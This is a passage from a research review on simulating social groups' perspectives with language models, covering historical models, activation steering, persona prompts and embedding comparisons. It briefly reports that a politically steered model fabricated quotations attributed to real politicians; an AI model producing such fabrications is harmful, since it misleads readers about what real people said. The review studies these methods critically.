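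Talkie may have a similar lag. When Nelson and Einhorn tried to identify its historical perspective, its assumptions and language seemed closer to those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to those of the years between the wars. They call their experiments preliminary, and a model's answers about its own outlook are weak evidence. Still, a researcher using Talkie to study attitudes in 1930 would need to show that it doesn't mostly reproduce the attitudes of 1900.

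### Anachronism as a test

An anachronism is a fact, word or assumption that doesn't belong to the period a model is supposed to represent. Nelson and Einhorn give the example of "African-American" in a discussion of the early twentieth century. An anachronism is evidence against a simulation, but a simulation without any can still be inaccurate.

Anachronisms are also easy to miss. Underwood and colleagues (2025) found that readers could tell real historical passages from a model's imitations when they saw the two side by side, but not necessarily when they judged a passage alone. A historian who reads simulated answers one at a time may therefore accept many that they would reject after comparing them with real passages.

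*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". One trained classifier estimates whether an answer reads like authentic historical text, and another estimates its date. Claude Sonnet then judges the content by comparing the answer with the original passage and, for harder questions, with several wrong or ill-fitting alternatives.

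For open models, Underwood and colleagues also checked whether the model gave the real passage a higher probability than the alternatives:

| | Filling gaps in a passage | Writing in a given context |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, before chat training | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Talkie web (same size, web text) | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% |

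On this measure, the training text mattered far more than model size. Fine-tuning brought the smaller Qwen close to Talkie at filling gaps, but not at the harder task of fitting a passage to a social context. The ranking changed when models had to write their own answers. The historical models did much worse than the commercial ones, though no model was fully convincing. A bounded model may therefore be more useful for measuring probabilities or hidden states than for interviewing simulated people from the past.

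### Many perspectives in one period

A model can avoid every anachronism and still give the wrong group's view. One question in Chronologic is about how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The context is a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who credits Indians themselves and points out that they founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One alternative answer, from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, gives Macaulay the decisive role.

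Both texts fall within Talkie's cut-off, and training a model on both does not make it favor Basu's views over the commission's. Like a static embedding, it reflects whoever was published most often in English. A researcher can prompt it to answer as an Indian nationalist, but this has the original problem with prompting, because colonial officials also wrote a great deal about what Indian nationalists thought.

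## Steering a model's activations toward a group

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing the model's input, as prompting does, or its weights, as fine-tuning does. It requires a model with open weights but very little storage, since one vector can represent a group. Researchers can also strengthen, weaken or reverse the vector's effect, which is hard to do with a prompt. The method depends on whether one vector can capture what distinguishes the group.

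### Building and adding the vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, has six steps:

1. Collect two sets of contrasting texts, such as statements by liberals and by conservatives on the same topics, or answers to the same questions under two personas.
2. Run each text through the model and record its hidden state at every layer, usually at the last token.
3. At each layer, average the hidden states for each set and subtract one average from the other.
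4. Choose a layer at which to intervene.
5. Multiply the difference by a strength, α, and add it to the hidden state of each token as the model generates its answer.
6. Try a range of strengths in both directions, on questions that played no part in building the vector. Score the answers for content and, separately, for coherence.

In symbols, with *h* for a hidden state and *A* and *B* for the two sets,

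$$v=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}h_i-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j\in B}h_j,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

This is the arithmetic of a semantic axis, with whole texts in place of antonyms.

The layer where two groups are easiest to distinguish may be a poor place to steer. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets most accurately using activations from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But no later layers process a change made there, so Tam steered at layer 18 of 32.

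Adding any large vector to a model's activations will change its answers in some way. A fair test therefore also adds random vectors of the same length and counts only the effect beyond what they produce. Studies scale α differently, so a strength of 20 in one may be weaker than a strength of 2 in another. Strengths are easier to compare when studies report the added vector's length as a percentage of the hidden state's length, which was 15% to 30% in Tam's tests.

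### Choosing the strength

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and used GPT-4.1 to score the outputs. As strength increased, the target behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths.

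There is also a reason to expect sudden jumps. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence for a persona, while steering changes how probable the persona was to begin with. The two effects add up on the scale of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+e+k\alpha$$

Here *p* is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, *b* the language model's starting point, *e* the evidence from the prompt and *k* the effect of one unit of steering. On yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as moral nihilism, predictions from an equation of this kind correlated at .98 with Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit the equation.

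Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 2%, and each step in steering strength adds 2 to the log-odds. The probability rises to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. The same step therefore changes the probability less when the model was nearly certain than when it was undecided. A researcher who compares percentage-point shifts across questions could mistake the model's initial certainty for a fact about the group, and comparing changes in log-odds avoids this mistake.

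### Attention heads, sparse features and single neurons

Steering can also target individual attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. In an attention-head intervention, the researcher trains a separate probe on each head's output, selects the heads whose probes best predict the group, and steers only those heads.

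A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers can name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the hidden state. Tam trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time, and used them to inspect the partisan direction. Of the ten features with the most weight, five were recognisable themes, each used almost entirely by one party. One responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic language about voting rights. A third of the ten responded to combative language from either party, so a high weight doesn't guarantee a partisan meaning.

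Steering can target as little as one neuron. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to control whether a fictional texting partner was guarded or warm. They wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, found neurons in Qwen3.5-4B whose activity differed between them, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. Three language models then rated how distant the character's replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering and 2.58 to 2.96 with it, compared with 1.17 to 2.00 for equally strong steering of three random neurons.

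Guardedness is a way of treating another person, not the perspective of a social group, so the result doesn't show that a neuron could represent a group's perspective. The study is more useful for its controls, because without the random neurons the whole rise would have looked specific to neuron 7515. Chawla and Dhiman also checked for side effects by asking the steered character for 9 times 6. It gave the answer in only one of three trials at this strength, and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". A survey researcher could easily mistake such evasion for a group's reluctance to answer.

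### Steering along a partisan direction

The strongest evidence is for political perspective. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three older 7B models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which summarises a voting record as a number from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

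For politicians left out of training, the average prediction of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of .86 to .89 with the real scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about .15. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones.

Much of that correlation requires only knowing each politician's party. Suppose the parties are equal in size and don't overlap, and a probe separates them perfectly. Its rank correlation is then

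$$\rho=0.75+0.25\,\rho_w$$

where ρ<sub>w</sub> is the rank correlation within each party. Ordering members at random within their parties would already give .75, and a score of .87 implies a ρ<sub>w</sub> of about .5. On these assumptions, the probes do distinguish moderates from hardliners, but much less well than the headline figure suggests.

The same probes also worked on news outlets, which they had never been trained on. When the models wrote as each of 400 outlets, the probes' predictions correlated at .72 to .80 with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant. This stronger result makes it unlikely that the models had merely memorised politicians' scores.

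Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. At the better settings, the correlation between steering strength and slant was .61 for Llama 2 and about .4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. At strengths above 30, the essays became incoherent or incomplete.

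#### Other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried a similar intervention on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They used the difference of means instead of the probe's weights, citing earlier evidence that it steers better. They computed the vectors from English texts labelled liberal or conservative and steered 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total. They tested the model on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, using 11 phrasings of the instructions.

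In English, the answers moved in the intended direction with every phrasing, and almost all were usable. The English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the direction isn't tied to English vocabulary. But at a strength of 25, steering in the liberal direction raised the number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so the liberal shift in Turkish is based on fewer than half the propositions. Steering in the conservative direction similarly left 25.6 Romanian answers unusable. A strength tuned in one language therefore has to be checked again before it is used in another.

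#### What the partisan direction carries

Tam built a direction from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. With the difference of means, the figure was only 71.5%, which Tam takes as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions.

If a probe separates two groups better than the difference of means does, that gap doesn't by itself mean that separating them takes more than one direction, because the probe is also a single direction. The difference of means doesn't account for how much tweets vary for other reasons, such as topic and length, whereas a trained probe gives less weight to directions where that variation is large. Suppose two groups differ by 1 unit on each of two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 10 on the second. The difference of means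 weights both dimensions equally and correctly ranks a random pair of tweets, one from each group, about 56% of the time. A direction that gives little weight to the noisy dimension does so about 76% of the time.

Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when steered left, and that it would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering also affected responses to some prompts with no political content. When asked where to move, the model recommended Austin and Portland if steered left and Oklahoma City and Omaha if steered right. Its recommendations for cars and home energy didn't take on a partisan slant.

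Other completions didn't match the parties' positions. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it warned of a "grave threat" to democracy when pushed left, and when pushed right it called the idea "a power grab by Trump" and then argued that a larger court would be constitutional. These examples suggest that the direction controls the model's partisan tone more reliably than its opinions, although Tam calls the effects systematic and predictable.

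The steered model also generated fake quotations and attributed them to real people, including Barack Obama and the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. The people quoted were usually from the political side the model was steered toward. A researcher who classifies steered text by the sources it cites would therefore find it convincingly partisan even where the content is fabricated.

Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either. After Tam subtracted the part of each hidden state that lay along the direction, the model still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", so some partisan information must lie outside the direction or reappear in later layers.

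### Demographic vectors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, extend steering from two parties to a whole population. Their method, PSII, builds a vector for each value of attributes such as religion, education and marital status:

1. Instruct the model to play people with a given attribute value, such as "divorced", and ask each of them a fixed set of questions.
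2. Average the hidden states over all the answers for that value.
3. Subtract the average over every value of the same attribute.
4. To simulate a respondent, describe the person in the prompt and add the matching vectors, each at a layer chosen for its attribute.
5. Add random noise to the vectors, so that people with the same attributes don't all answer alike.

PSII also translates each prompt into one of five languages and adds a vector trained on text in that language. These "value vectors" are supposed to supply a cultural outlook, but the method picks the language at random, so a simulated Egyptian could receive the Russian vector. The random choice adds variety but can't represent the respondent's own culture.

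Wang and colleagues simulated 100 World Values Survey respondents answering 259 questions. In the table, the first figure is the KL divergence from the real answer distributions, and the second is the difference in entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the options. Lower is better for both.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 1.22 / .54 | .89 / .50 | .81 / .38 | .86 / .46 |
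| PSII | .48 / .03 | .58 / .21 | .40 / .00 | .56 / .08 |
| PSII without noise | .72 / .23 | .73 / .33 | .57 / .21 | .68 / .28 |
| PSII without demographic vectors | .97 / .39 | .79 / .39 | .67 / .27 | .72 / .33 |

PSII clearly produced more varied answers than persona prompts and came closer to the real distributions. The demographic vectors contributed the most, but between 32% and 49% of the improvement in KL divergence disappeared without the noise. Noise spreads answers over more options whether or not it captures any real difference between people, and it can't create correlations between a person's opinions.

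As with PARADE, a realistic overall mix of answers from 100 people around the world is little evidence that the answers for any single group are realistic. A simple additional check would be to shuffle the vectors among the simulated respondents. If the fit stayed the same, the vectors would be adding variety without matching opinions to the right people. Wang and colleagues also chose the layers by their fit to survey answers, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

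They attribute the uniform answers from ordinary persona prompts to a "diversity collapse". The hidden states of 500 simulated people spread out in the middle layers and bunched together again near the end. Some bunching is expected, though, because the last layers prepare the next token and every simulated person is about to write a number.

### Moving the meaning or the answer label

A vector built from multiple-choice questions may push the model towards a letter rather than an opinion. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with those answers always labelled A, B and C. They then relabelled the options without changing the vectors. A vector that encoded the meaning of "expected" should have favoured whichever letter now stood for that answer, while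 one that encoded the label should have kept favouring C.

Averaged over four models, the steering vectors favoured the original answer letters over the intended meaning under all five alternative labellings. With the original labels, the vectors raised the target's log-likelihood relative to the opposing answer by 4.63. After relabelling, the gain was 3.00 to 4.13 for the original letters and -0.97 to 2.18 for the intended meaning. A component with 15% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96% of the label effect.

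The label effect almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues took the hidden states from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. Taking them at that point is a sensible precaution when building a vector from survey items, although removing the label effect doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the meaning.

The problem isn't universal. On a set of moral judgements, the same method followed the meaning under all five relabellings, and one of the four models, Qwen, often departed from the general pattern. Opinion research is still at risk, because surveys often list agreement first. A vector for "conservative" built from items where conservatives mostly chose A could look successful on every similar item. Reversing the options during testing exposes this.

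Free-text answers are a further check and can contradict multiple-choice results. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for two Llama 2 models. The vector for refusing requests had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on free-text ones. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, increased sycophancy only in free-text answers.

### Predicting which vectors will work

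Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training data that steering would be unreliable. Across 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering vector.

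Both are easy to check before steering. The first check is the cosine between each pair's difference and the average of all the differences. Even unrelated differences of equal length have a cosine of about 1/√*n* with their own average, where *n* is the number of pairs, so with 100 pairs a cosine of .1 indicates no agreement.

Bas and Novak appear to contradict the second finding. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples barely correlated with steering success (-.05). But they measured the raw difference between averages, whereas Braun measured separation relative to the spread of the examples. If the averages are 10 units apart, the two sets of examples overlap heavily when the standard deviation is 20 but barely overlap when it is 2. The tasks also differed, since Bas and Novak scored free text. Braun's checks are therefore worth making, but only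 as a screen before testing the vector on written answers.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. This is a serious problem for measuring associations. If a researcher uses the cosine between a "conservative" vector and a "religious" one to measure how strongly the two are associated, another equally effective "conservative" vector could produce a different value. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the measurement with vectors built from several types of prompt.

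How well steering works also depends on the kind of target. In Bas and Novak's comparison, steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 against 87.9). It scored much lower than prompting for recognisable social types such as vegan advocates and religious people (67.1 against 88.7), and lower still for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply knowledge. Group perspectives probably need both, because a union member's views, for example, include beliefs about particular employers, laws and events.

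### Steering and human similarity judgements

A steering vector can change a model's answers as intended without making the model relate concepts to one another the way people do. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested this with 46 round things, both plants and artefacts. People and two Gemma 2 models chose which of two items was more like a third, either in size or in kind. The researchers turned each set of choices into a two-dimensional map and measured how well the models' maps matched the human ones.

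Prompting gave more accurate choices than the difference of means, sparse autoencoders or task vectors. All of the methods reproduced the human maps poorly, especially for size. Studdiford and colleagues suspect that people judging size are still influenced by what kind of thing each item is, while a well-prompted model relies almost entirely on size. That would make the model's choices more accurate but less like people's.

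The dissociation matters for group perspectives, which also consist of judgements that influence one another. A steered model could give the typical conservative answers on taxes and on religion but relate the two topics in a way that conservatives don't. However, the models are small, and fruit and balls are very different from political opinions.

### Is a group's perspective one direction?

Every method in this section assumes that adding the same vector, or the same few vectors, can turn a model's default perspective into a group's. American partisanship supports this assumption best. A linear probe predicts it as well as a non-linear one, the direction found for politicians also applies to news outlets, and steering along that direction changes what models write. Kim and colleagues cite political research in which a single left–right dimension summarises Americans' positions on a wide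 range of issues.

However, Kim and colleagues trained their probes on DW-NOMINATE scores, which reduce each voting record to one number. The results show that a model's hidden states represent that number linearly, but they can't rule out other differences between liberal and conservative perspectives. Kim and colleagues expect a single line to work less well in countries where politics is less polarised.

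#### More than one political dimension

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits left and right into four contrasts: equality versus markets, global versus national outlooks, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. This might be necessary because a single left-right scale can't describe a party like France's National Front, which people usually call far right but which has supported left-leaning economic policies.

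Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and built a separate vector for each contrast in eight small models. In Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a similarity of .85 with the vector for authority, a right-wing idea, in an early layer and -.17 in a late layer. Probes trained on a plain left–right distinction did well on familiar kinds of statements but worse than the four separate probes on statements from other questionnaires.

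This is good evidence against using one political vector for everything, particularly in early layers. But Hu and colleagues treat low similarity between the four contrasts as a sign of success, which isn't right for measuring a group. An accurate model of a group should match the correlations between its members' views, whether or not they are zero. If members' economic and religious views go together, the model should connect them too.

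#### Why an added vector preserves relations

A further objection follows from the algebra. If steering adds α*v* to the hidden states of both words in an antonym pair, their difference stays the same:

$$(p+\alpha v)-(q+\alpha v)=p-q$$

Adding the same vector, α*v*, to every word's activation doesn't change the direction of any semantic axis at that layer, or the cosines between axes. It changes each word's dot product with an axis *a* by the same amount, α(*v* · *a*). If it moves "church" toward the positive end of an axis from bad to good, it moves "regulation" and "welfare" just as far in the same direction. A conservative perspective should raise some of these words and lower others.

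Later layers are non-linear, so they may turn this uniform push into different changes for different words. The essays and completions show that something of the kind does happen. Whether the resulting pattern is the group's own is an empirical question that a shift in average slant can't answer. Persona prompts do reorganise the relations among axes, as Kozlowski and colleagues found, so they are the natural comparison. A direct test would steer the model at one layer, measure its axes at a later one, and compare the changes with those under a persona prompt. (The spillover experiment described earlier avoided this limitation by pushing only one word at a time.)

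#### Where the vector comes from

A steering vector can contain only what was in the examples behind it:

| Study | Source of the vector | Whose view it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The model's hidden states for politicians' names, with their real voting scores | The model's picture of those politicians |
| Tam | Tweets by members of Congress | What politicians say in public |
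| Hu and colleagues | Statements by GPT-4o, based on definitions of left and right | GPT-4o's idea of left and right |
| Wang and colleagues | The model's own role-played answers | The model's idea of each demographic group |

The problem in the last row is the most worrying. If a model exaggerates a group's traits when it plays a member, the average of its role-played answers contains the same exaggeration, and adding that average to the hidden states puts it into every later answer. For example, the Straattaal personas were more favourable to Straattaal than its real speakers are. A vector built from those answers would probably contain the same error, and increasing its strength could make the error worse. Adding noise would vary the simulated speakers' opinions, but they would still centre on the wrong average.

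Building the vector from text by the group's own members removes this source of error if the contrasting texts match in topic and genre. Otherwise the vector may encode what the group writes about instead of what it thinks. Tam's tweets are the group's own writing when the group is politicians, but not when it is ordinary voters, who may hold looser combinations of opinions and express them quite differently.

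## Prompted perspectives compared with embeddings of a group's own texts

If a persona prompt gives a model a group's perspective, it should rearrange the model's concepts much as training only on that group's texts would. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski and colleagues tested this for American liberals and conservatives, using eight language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

### How the comparison works

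1. Give a model one of four system prompts: "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", the same for a conservative Republican, an instruction to be a helpful AI assistant, or nothing.
2. Under each prompt, compute vectors for 9,493 common words and build 33 semantic axes from hidden states. Each persona therefore has its own good–bad axis, its own soft–hard axis and so on.
3. Compute the cosine between every two axes, which gives 528 pairs.
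4. Subtract the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's.
5. Train word2vec separately on liberal and conservative texts, build the same 33 axes in each embedding, and subtract in the same way. Average the differences over three random seeds.
6. Correlate the model's 528 differences with word2vec's.

Each side's corpus has 69 million tokens. About 56% is news published between 2016 and 2020, from sites such as HuffPost and the Washington Post on one side and Breitbart and Fox News on the other. The rest is political podcasts and campaign emails from 2022 and 2023. The two sides have equal amounts of each genre.

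Step 4 is necessary because most of the geometry is the same for everyone. "Lawyer" is close to "attorney" and kind–cruel is close to good–bad, whoever is speaking. Suppose the shared part of the cosines has a standard deviation of .20 across the 528 pairs, and the part specific to a persona has one of .05. Two systems that agreed only on the shared part would still correlate at

$$\frac{.20^2}{.20^2+.05^2}=.94$$

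A high correlation between a conservative persona and a conservative embedding would therefore mean very little. Subtracting removes the part that the perspectives share and leaves only what changes with the perspective.

The subtraction also hides some errors. If both personas overstate the link between softness and goodness by the same amount, the error cancels. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that tripled every difference between liberals and conservatives would score just as well as one that got the sizes right. The test therefore can't detect exaggeration, which is among the most common faults of simulated respondents.

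### What changes under a persona

In Llama 3.1 8B, the liberal–conservative axis changes by far the most. These are some of the cosines that move:

| Association | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "liberal" with "us" | .52 | -.48 |
| "liberal" with "good" | .39 | -.47 |
| "collective" with "good" | .29 | .02 to .07 |
| "hard" with "good" | -.02 | .29 |
| "hard" with "strong" | .26 | .55 |

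The reversal also shows up in individual words. The correlation between how liberal a word is and how good it is is .75 under the liberal persona and −.79 under the conservative persona, compared with .02 with no prompt and .21 for the helpful assistant. These figures come from more than 9,000 words, but they are not much stronger evidence than the cosines in the table, because when two axes turn towards each other, the positions of most words on them automatically become more alike.

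The change for "liberal" largely restates the prompt, because telling a model it is a liberal Democrat should be enough to make it associate liberals with "us". The other rows are more informative because the prompt doesn't mention hardness or collectives, yet the changes fit earlier research that traces the partisan divide to individualism and to ideas about strictness and care. Soft–hard is also among the four axes that change most in both Qwen models and both Gemma models.

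The liberal-minus-conservative differences from the eight models correlated with one another at .84 on average, and with the differences in word2vec at .64 on average. Kozlowski and colleagues provisionally conclude that prompting a model with a persona produces a space resembling the one that training on that perspective's texts would produce.

They also repeated the spillover test under each persona, pushing the model along one axis while it rated a word on another. A persona's own cosines correlated with its spillovers at .59 for the liberal and .74 for the conservative, compared with .44 and .57 for the opposite persona's cosines. Differences between the personas' cosines correlated with differences in their spillovers at .69. The new arrangement therefore affects the model's answers, although either persona's geometry predicts much of the spillover.

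The figure of .64 may be slightly too high. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their word2vec settings after trying several configurations, without preregistering the choice. If agreement with the language models guided that choice, some of the agreement comes from the selection. One unusual setting adds each word's two word2vec vectors together instead of discarding the neighbour vector, which gives more weight to words that occur side by side.

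### Does the match depend on one axis?

The liberal–conservative axis is in 32 of the 528 pairs. The five largest differences among those 32 range from .76 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the average size of a difference over all pairs is .099. Large values strongly affect a correlation, so these few pairs could account for most of the correlation here.

Suppose that in both systems the differences have a standard deviation of .5 for those 32 pairs and .1 for the other 496, which would fit the reported average of .099. Suppose too that the two systems agree perfectly on the 32 pairs and not at all on the rest. Treating the average difference as zero, the overall correlation would be

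$$r=\frac{32\times .5^2}{32\times .5^2+496\times .1^2}=.62$$

That is almost the published result. In this extreme case, the language models would have reproduced only each party's preference for itself, not how liberals and conservatives differ on hardness, gender or collectives.

Kozlowski and colleagues do not report the correlation without the liberal–conservative axis, though computing it would take only a few lines of code. Without that result, the .64 is good evidence that personas reproduce partisan loyalty and much weaker evidence that they reproduce the rest of the relational structure. A lower correlation for the remaining 496 pairs would not by itself show that personas reproduce the rest poorly, because word2vec measures small differences less reliably. The 528 pairs come from only 33 axes, so a confidence interval should come from resampling axes rather than pairs.

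### Do partisan media stand for partisans?

The word2vec corpora contain material by journalists, podcasters and campaign staff. Kozlowski and colleagues describe the outlet labels as proxies for ideological stance and did not label individual articles.

Americans' news habits give the labels some support. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (2025) lists Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Wire among the few sources that Republicans use and trust more than Democrats do, and all three are in the conservative corpus. But the sorting is far from complete. Florida Daily's *Survey Highlights Sharp Contrast in News Sources for GOP vs. Democratic Voters* reports that, in the same survey, 22% of Republicans regularly get news from CBS News, which is in the liberal corpus, and only 12% from the Daily Wire.

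The liberal news list includes large general newsrooms such as CBS News, NPR and the Washington Post, while the conservative list includes many sites devoted mostly to commentary, such as RedState and American Thinker. Some of the apparent difference between liberals and conservatives may therefore be a difference between reporting and opinion.

Ordinary partisans' own writing gives a less uniform picture. In *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025) trained word embeddings on comments by about 672,000 left-wing and 430,000 right-wing Reddit users. They measured how strongly a word's closeness to the writers' own side went with its closeness to morality:

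| Where the comments appeared | Left-wing users | Right-wing users |
|---|---|---|
| Forums dominated by their own side | .24 | .40 |
| – political forums only | .26 | .43 |
| – non-political forums only | .24 | .23 |
| Non-political forums with a mixed audience | .25 | .12 |

Both groups associate their own side with morality in every setting, as the personas do. But right-wing users make this association more than three times as strongly among their own side as the same users do in mixed company. Mamakos and colleagues suggest that these users may censor themselves in mixed company.

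Measurement error is another possible reason. In the mixed forums, the words that right-wing users associated most with the left included "arts", "zoo" and "hostel", so the partisan axis probably reflected meanings unrelated to politics.

The correlations of .75 and .79 under the personas are much higher, but they aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and one study measured morality while the other measured goodness. A fairer comparison would use the same word-level correlation in the partisan word2vec models, which Kozlowski and colleagues don't report.

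A researcher who trains an embedding on a group's writing has to choose texts written for a particular audience, and that choice can considerably change the strength of an association. Partisan news and campaign emails are political texts for a sympathetic audience, and right-wing Reddit users moralised most when they discussed politics with such an audience. A persona that matches these texts may therefore represent how conservatives talk about politics among themselves better than how they talk about music or parenting. Reddit users who post repeatedly in partisan forums also aren't typical voters. To test whether the personas match liberals and conservatives in general, a researcher would need to have both groups rate the same words on the same scales, then subtract one group's pattern of ratings from the other's.

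### Overlapping training text

The news articles in the word2vec corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers often use for training. The language models were therefore probably trained on many of the same articles, but Kozlowski and colleagues do not test for this overlap.

Such text plausibly shapes what the models do. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the training datasets of open-source models lean left, and that the political stances in them correlate strongly with the models' behaviour. Most of the models already showed this correlation before their developers trained them to be assistants. The correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the behaviour, though that is the natural explanation.

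Whether overlap is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is that a prompt can recover a perspective from the mixture of texts a model was trained on, the training data must include that perspective, so the method relies on overlap. But overlap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the result to other groups. American partisans publish an enormous amount of text under recognisable labels, and there is much less text to support a persona for Straattaal speakers or rural pensioners. A good match for Republicans therefore doesn't show that such a persona would work.

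Shared training text also weakens the evidence from agreement between models. Eight models that read the same web pages can learn the same caricature. The published averages allow a rough check. If word2vec measured the partisan differences perfectly, and the models resembled one another only because they all reflected those differences, two models that each correlate with word2vec at .64 should correlate with each other at .64², or .41. The actual figure is .84. Controlling for word2vec leaves a partial correlation of

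$$\frac{.84-.64^2}{1-.64^2}=.73$$

On this reading, the models' portrayals of liberals and conservatives have a good deal in common that is absent from the partisan texts. These common elements might include outsiders' stereotypes.

But noise in word2vec could produce the same gap. If only about 49% of the variance in word2vec's differences were real and the rest random, the true correlation between the models and the texts would be high enough to explain the whole .84. Training word2vec on two random halves of each corpus and correlating the resulting differences would show how much of the variance is noise.

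Researchers can test for overlap directly in two ways. They can compare a model with partisan texts written after its training ended, such as new emails from this study's growing archive of campaign emails. Because politics also changes over time, they should run the same comparison on an equally large set of older emails. Alternatively, they can use a model with published training data, remove every article in that data from the word2vec corpora, and check whether the match gets weaker.

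### Five word-association tasks

The partisan comparison treats word2vec as the standard. Yet static embeddings have errors of their own, and it is worth knowing which instrument is closer to people when both are measuring general associations, with no group in the prompt. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, compared five static embeddings with three prompted language models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The human answers came from existing collections of word associations. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group:

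| Task | Static embeddings | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose people's most common response to a word from three options | 78–83% | 80–87% |
| Produce that response without options | 5–6% | 30–36% |
| Find the word that links five cues | 16–24% | 27–36% |
| Choose the two most related words of three | 61–69% | 51–62% |
| The same, with only remote links | 62–66% | 38–63% |

Neither kind of model was human-like on all five. The language models were much better at finding words, and the static embeddings were usually better at comparing them. Given "fence, mask, salt", for example, most people pair "fence" with "mask", presumably because both keep something out or hidden.

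Static embeddings can lose their advantage at comparing words when language models are given more detailed prompts. When Song and colleagues used longer instructions with three worked examples, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the fourth task rose from 50.5% to 75%, above every static embedding. GPT-4.1 also slightly outperformed every static embedding on the fifth task, with 68%. Each figure for the fifth task is based on only 100 items, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

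Language models' advantage at finding words may come partly from the scoring. A static embedding had to rank 101,607 words by cosine similarity, and a word's nearest neighbours often include its own variants, such as "accepts" for "accept", which people seldom give as a response. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, while human associations often aren't. Song and colleagues acknowledge that using cosines for embeddings and prompts for language models makes it hard to tell differences in knowledge from differences in method.

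Static embeddings are therefore a reasonable way to measure associations between words the researcher has already chosen, as WEAT and semantic axes do. Prompted models are more useful for discovering which words people would bring up.

### Gender and careers

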